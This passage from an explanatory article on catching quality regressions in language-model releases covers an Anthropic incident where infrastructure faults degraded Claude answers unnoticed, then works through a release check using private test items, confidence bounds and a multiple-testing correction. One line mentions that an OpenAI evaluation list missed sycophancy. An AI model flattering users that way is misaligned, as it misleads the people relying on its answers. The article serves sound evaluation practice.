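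Anthropic's evaluations didn't detect the decline users were reporting. The company gives several reasons. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a damaged answer can still be correct. The evaluations were noisy, the three faults produced different symptoms on different hardware, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

The first fault was probably hard to catch with a benchmark. If a 500-item benchmark had run through the affected servers in early August, about four items would have gone to the wrong server. Even if the model had failed all four, its score would have dropped by less than one percentage point. The fault was far more visible to users, because after one message was misrouted, later messages in the conversation tended to go to the same wrong server. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted.

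Anthropic has since built more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. The weights were the same throughout, so the case provides no evidence about forgetting. A developer who finds a regression should therefore rerun the old version on the same servers before blaming the training, and should test new versions on the system customers will use.

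### A worked release check

Suppose the developer of the imaginary model is now deciding whether to release the new version. The first step is to list the abilities to test. Most should come from what customers ask the model to do, and the rest from known gaps in the usual suites. Joshi and colleagues' three-test shortcut is useful for choosing training settings but too narrow for a release decision, so the developer lists all ten of the model's abilities.

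The next step is to decide, before anyone sees the results, how large a loss in each ability is acceptable. Here the limit is three points for most abilities and two for admitting ignorance, where mistakes harm users more. Cutting a limit from three points to one requires about nine times as many items.

The test items should be private, meaning that nobody has published them, trained on them or used them to choose between checkpoints. The developer keeps a separate set for everyday work and replaces some of the private items after each release, because even a pass or fail result gives the training team a little information about the test.

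Both versions then answer the same 1,000 items for each ability. If L is the number of items lost, G the number gained and N the total, the largest loss that the result leaves plausible (at 95% confidence) is

(L − G) / N + 1.645 × √(L + G − (L − G)² / N) / N

An ability passes if this figure is below its limit. Half of the imaginary results look like this:

| Ability | Lost | Gained | Change in points | Largest plausible loss | Limit | Result |
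|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 160 | 40 | −12.0 | 14.2 | 3 | Fail |
| Long conversations | 150 | 50 | −10.0 | 12.3 | 3 | Fail |
| Summarising | 62 | 41 | −2.1 | 3.8 | 3 | Unclear |
| Writing | 55 | 50 | −0.5 | 2.2 | 3 | Pass |
| Admitting ignorance | 48 | 52 | +0.4 | 1.2 | 2 | Pass |

The other five pass. The summarising result is harder to judge. Tested alone, it has a p-value of 0.019, meaning a fall this large would occur by chance about 2% of the time if nothing had changed. But it was one of ten such tests, which makes it more likely that at least one would show such a result by chance.

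The Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which Pope and colleagues also use, allows for this. The developer sorts the ten p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.005, the second with 0.010, the third with 0.015 and so on. It then counts as real every loss up to the last p-value that falls below its threshold. The p-values for translation and long conversations are far below their thresholds. Summarising comes third, and its p-value of 0.019 is above 0.015, so the developer can't count that loss as real.

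That doesn't show that summarising is safe, because the true loss could still be as large as 3.8 points. The developer tests it again on 3,000 fresh items. The new version loses 165 and gains 159, so the largest plausible loss is now 1.2 points, and summarising passes. The developer needs to limit the number of retests in advance, because a bad version will eventually pass if it is retested enough times.

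The correction applies to claims that an ability got worse. The release rule doesn't need it, because a version must pass on every ability, so testing more abilities doesn't make it easier for a bad version to pass. It does mean that more good versions are rejected. Suppose no ability has changed, every limit is three points, and 10% of answers switch between right and wrong. With 1,000 items per ability, a harmless version would pass all ten tests only about 40% of the time. With 2,000, it would pass about 95% of the time. CapTrack's test of long conversations has 235 conversations, too few to support a three-point limit, because even if the measured score didn't change, a loss of about 3.4 points would still be plausible.

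A list of ten abilities can still omit an important one, as OpenAI's did with sycophancy. The developer therefore also runs a sample of real requests through both versions, has a model propose differences between the responses, and tests whether those differences also appear on requests the model hasn't seen. People review the confirmed differences, including rare ones, and the developer sets a separate test and limit for any that looks harmful.

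On these results the new version isn't ready to replace the old one, despite its eight-point gains in mathematics, coding and science. The developer could train it again with a lower learning rate and repeat the check with new private items, or offer the new version to programmers and keep the old one running for the translation agency.
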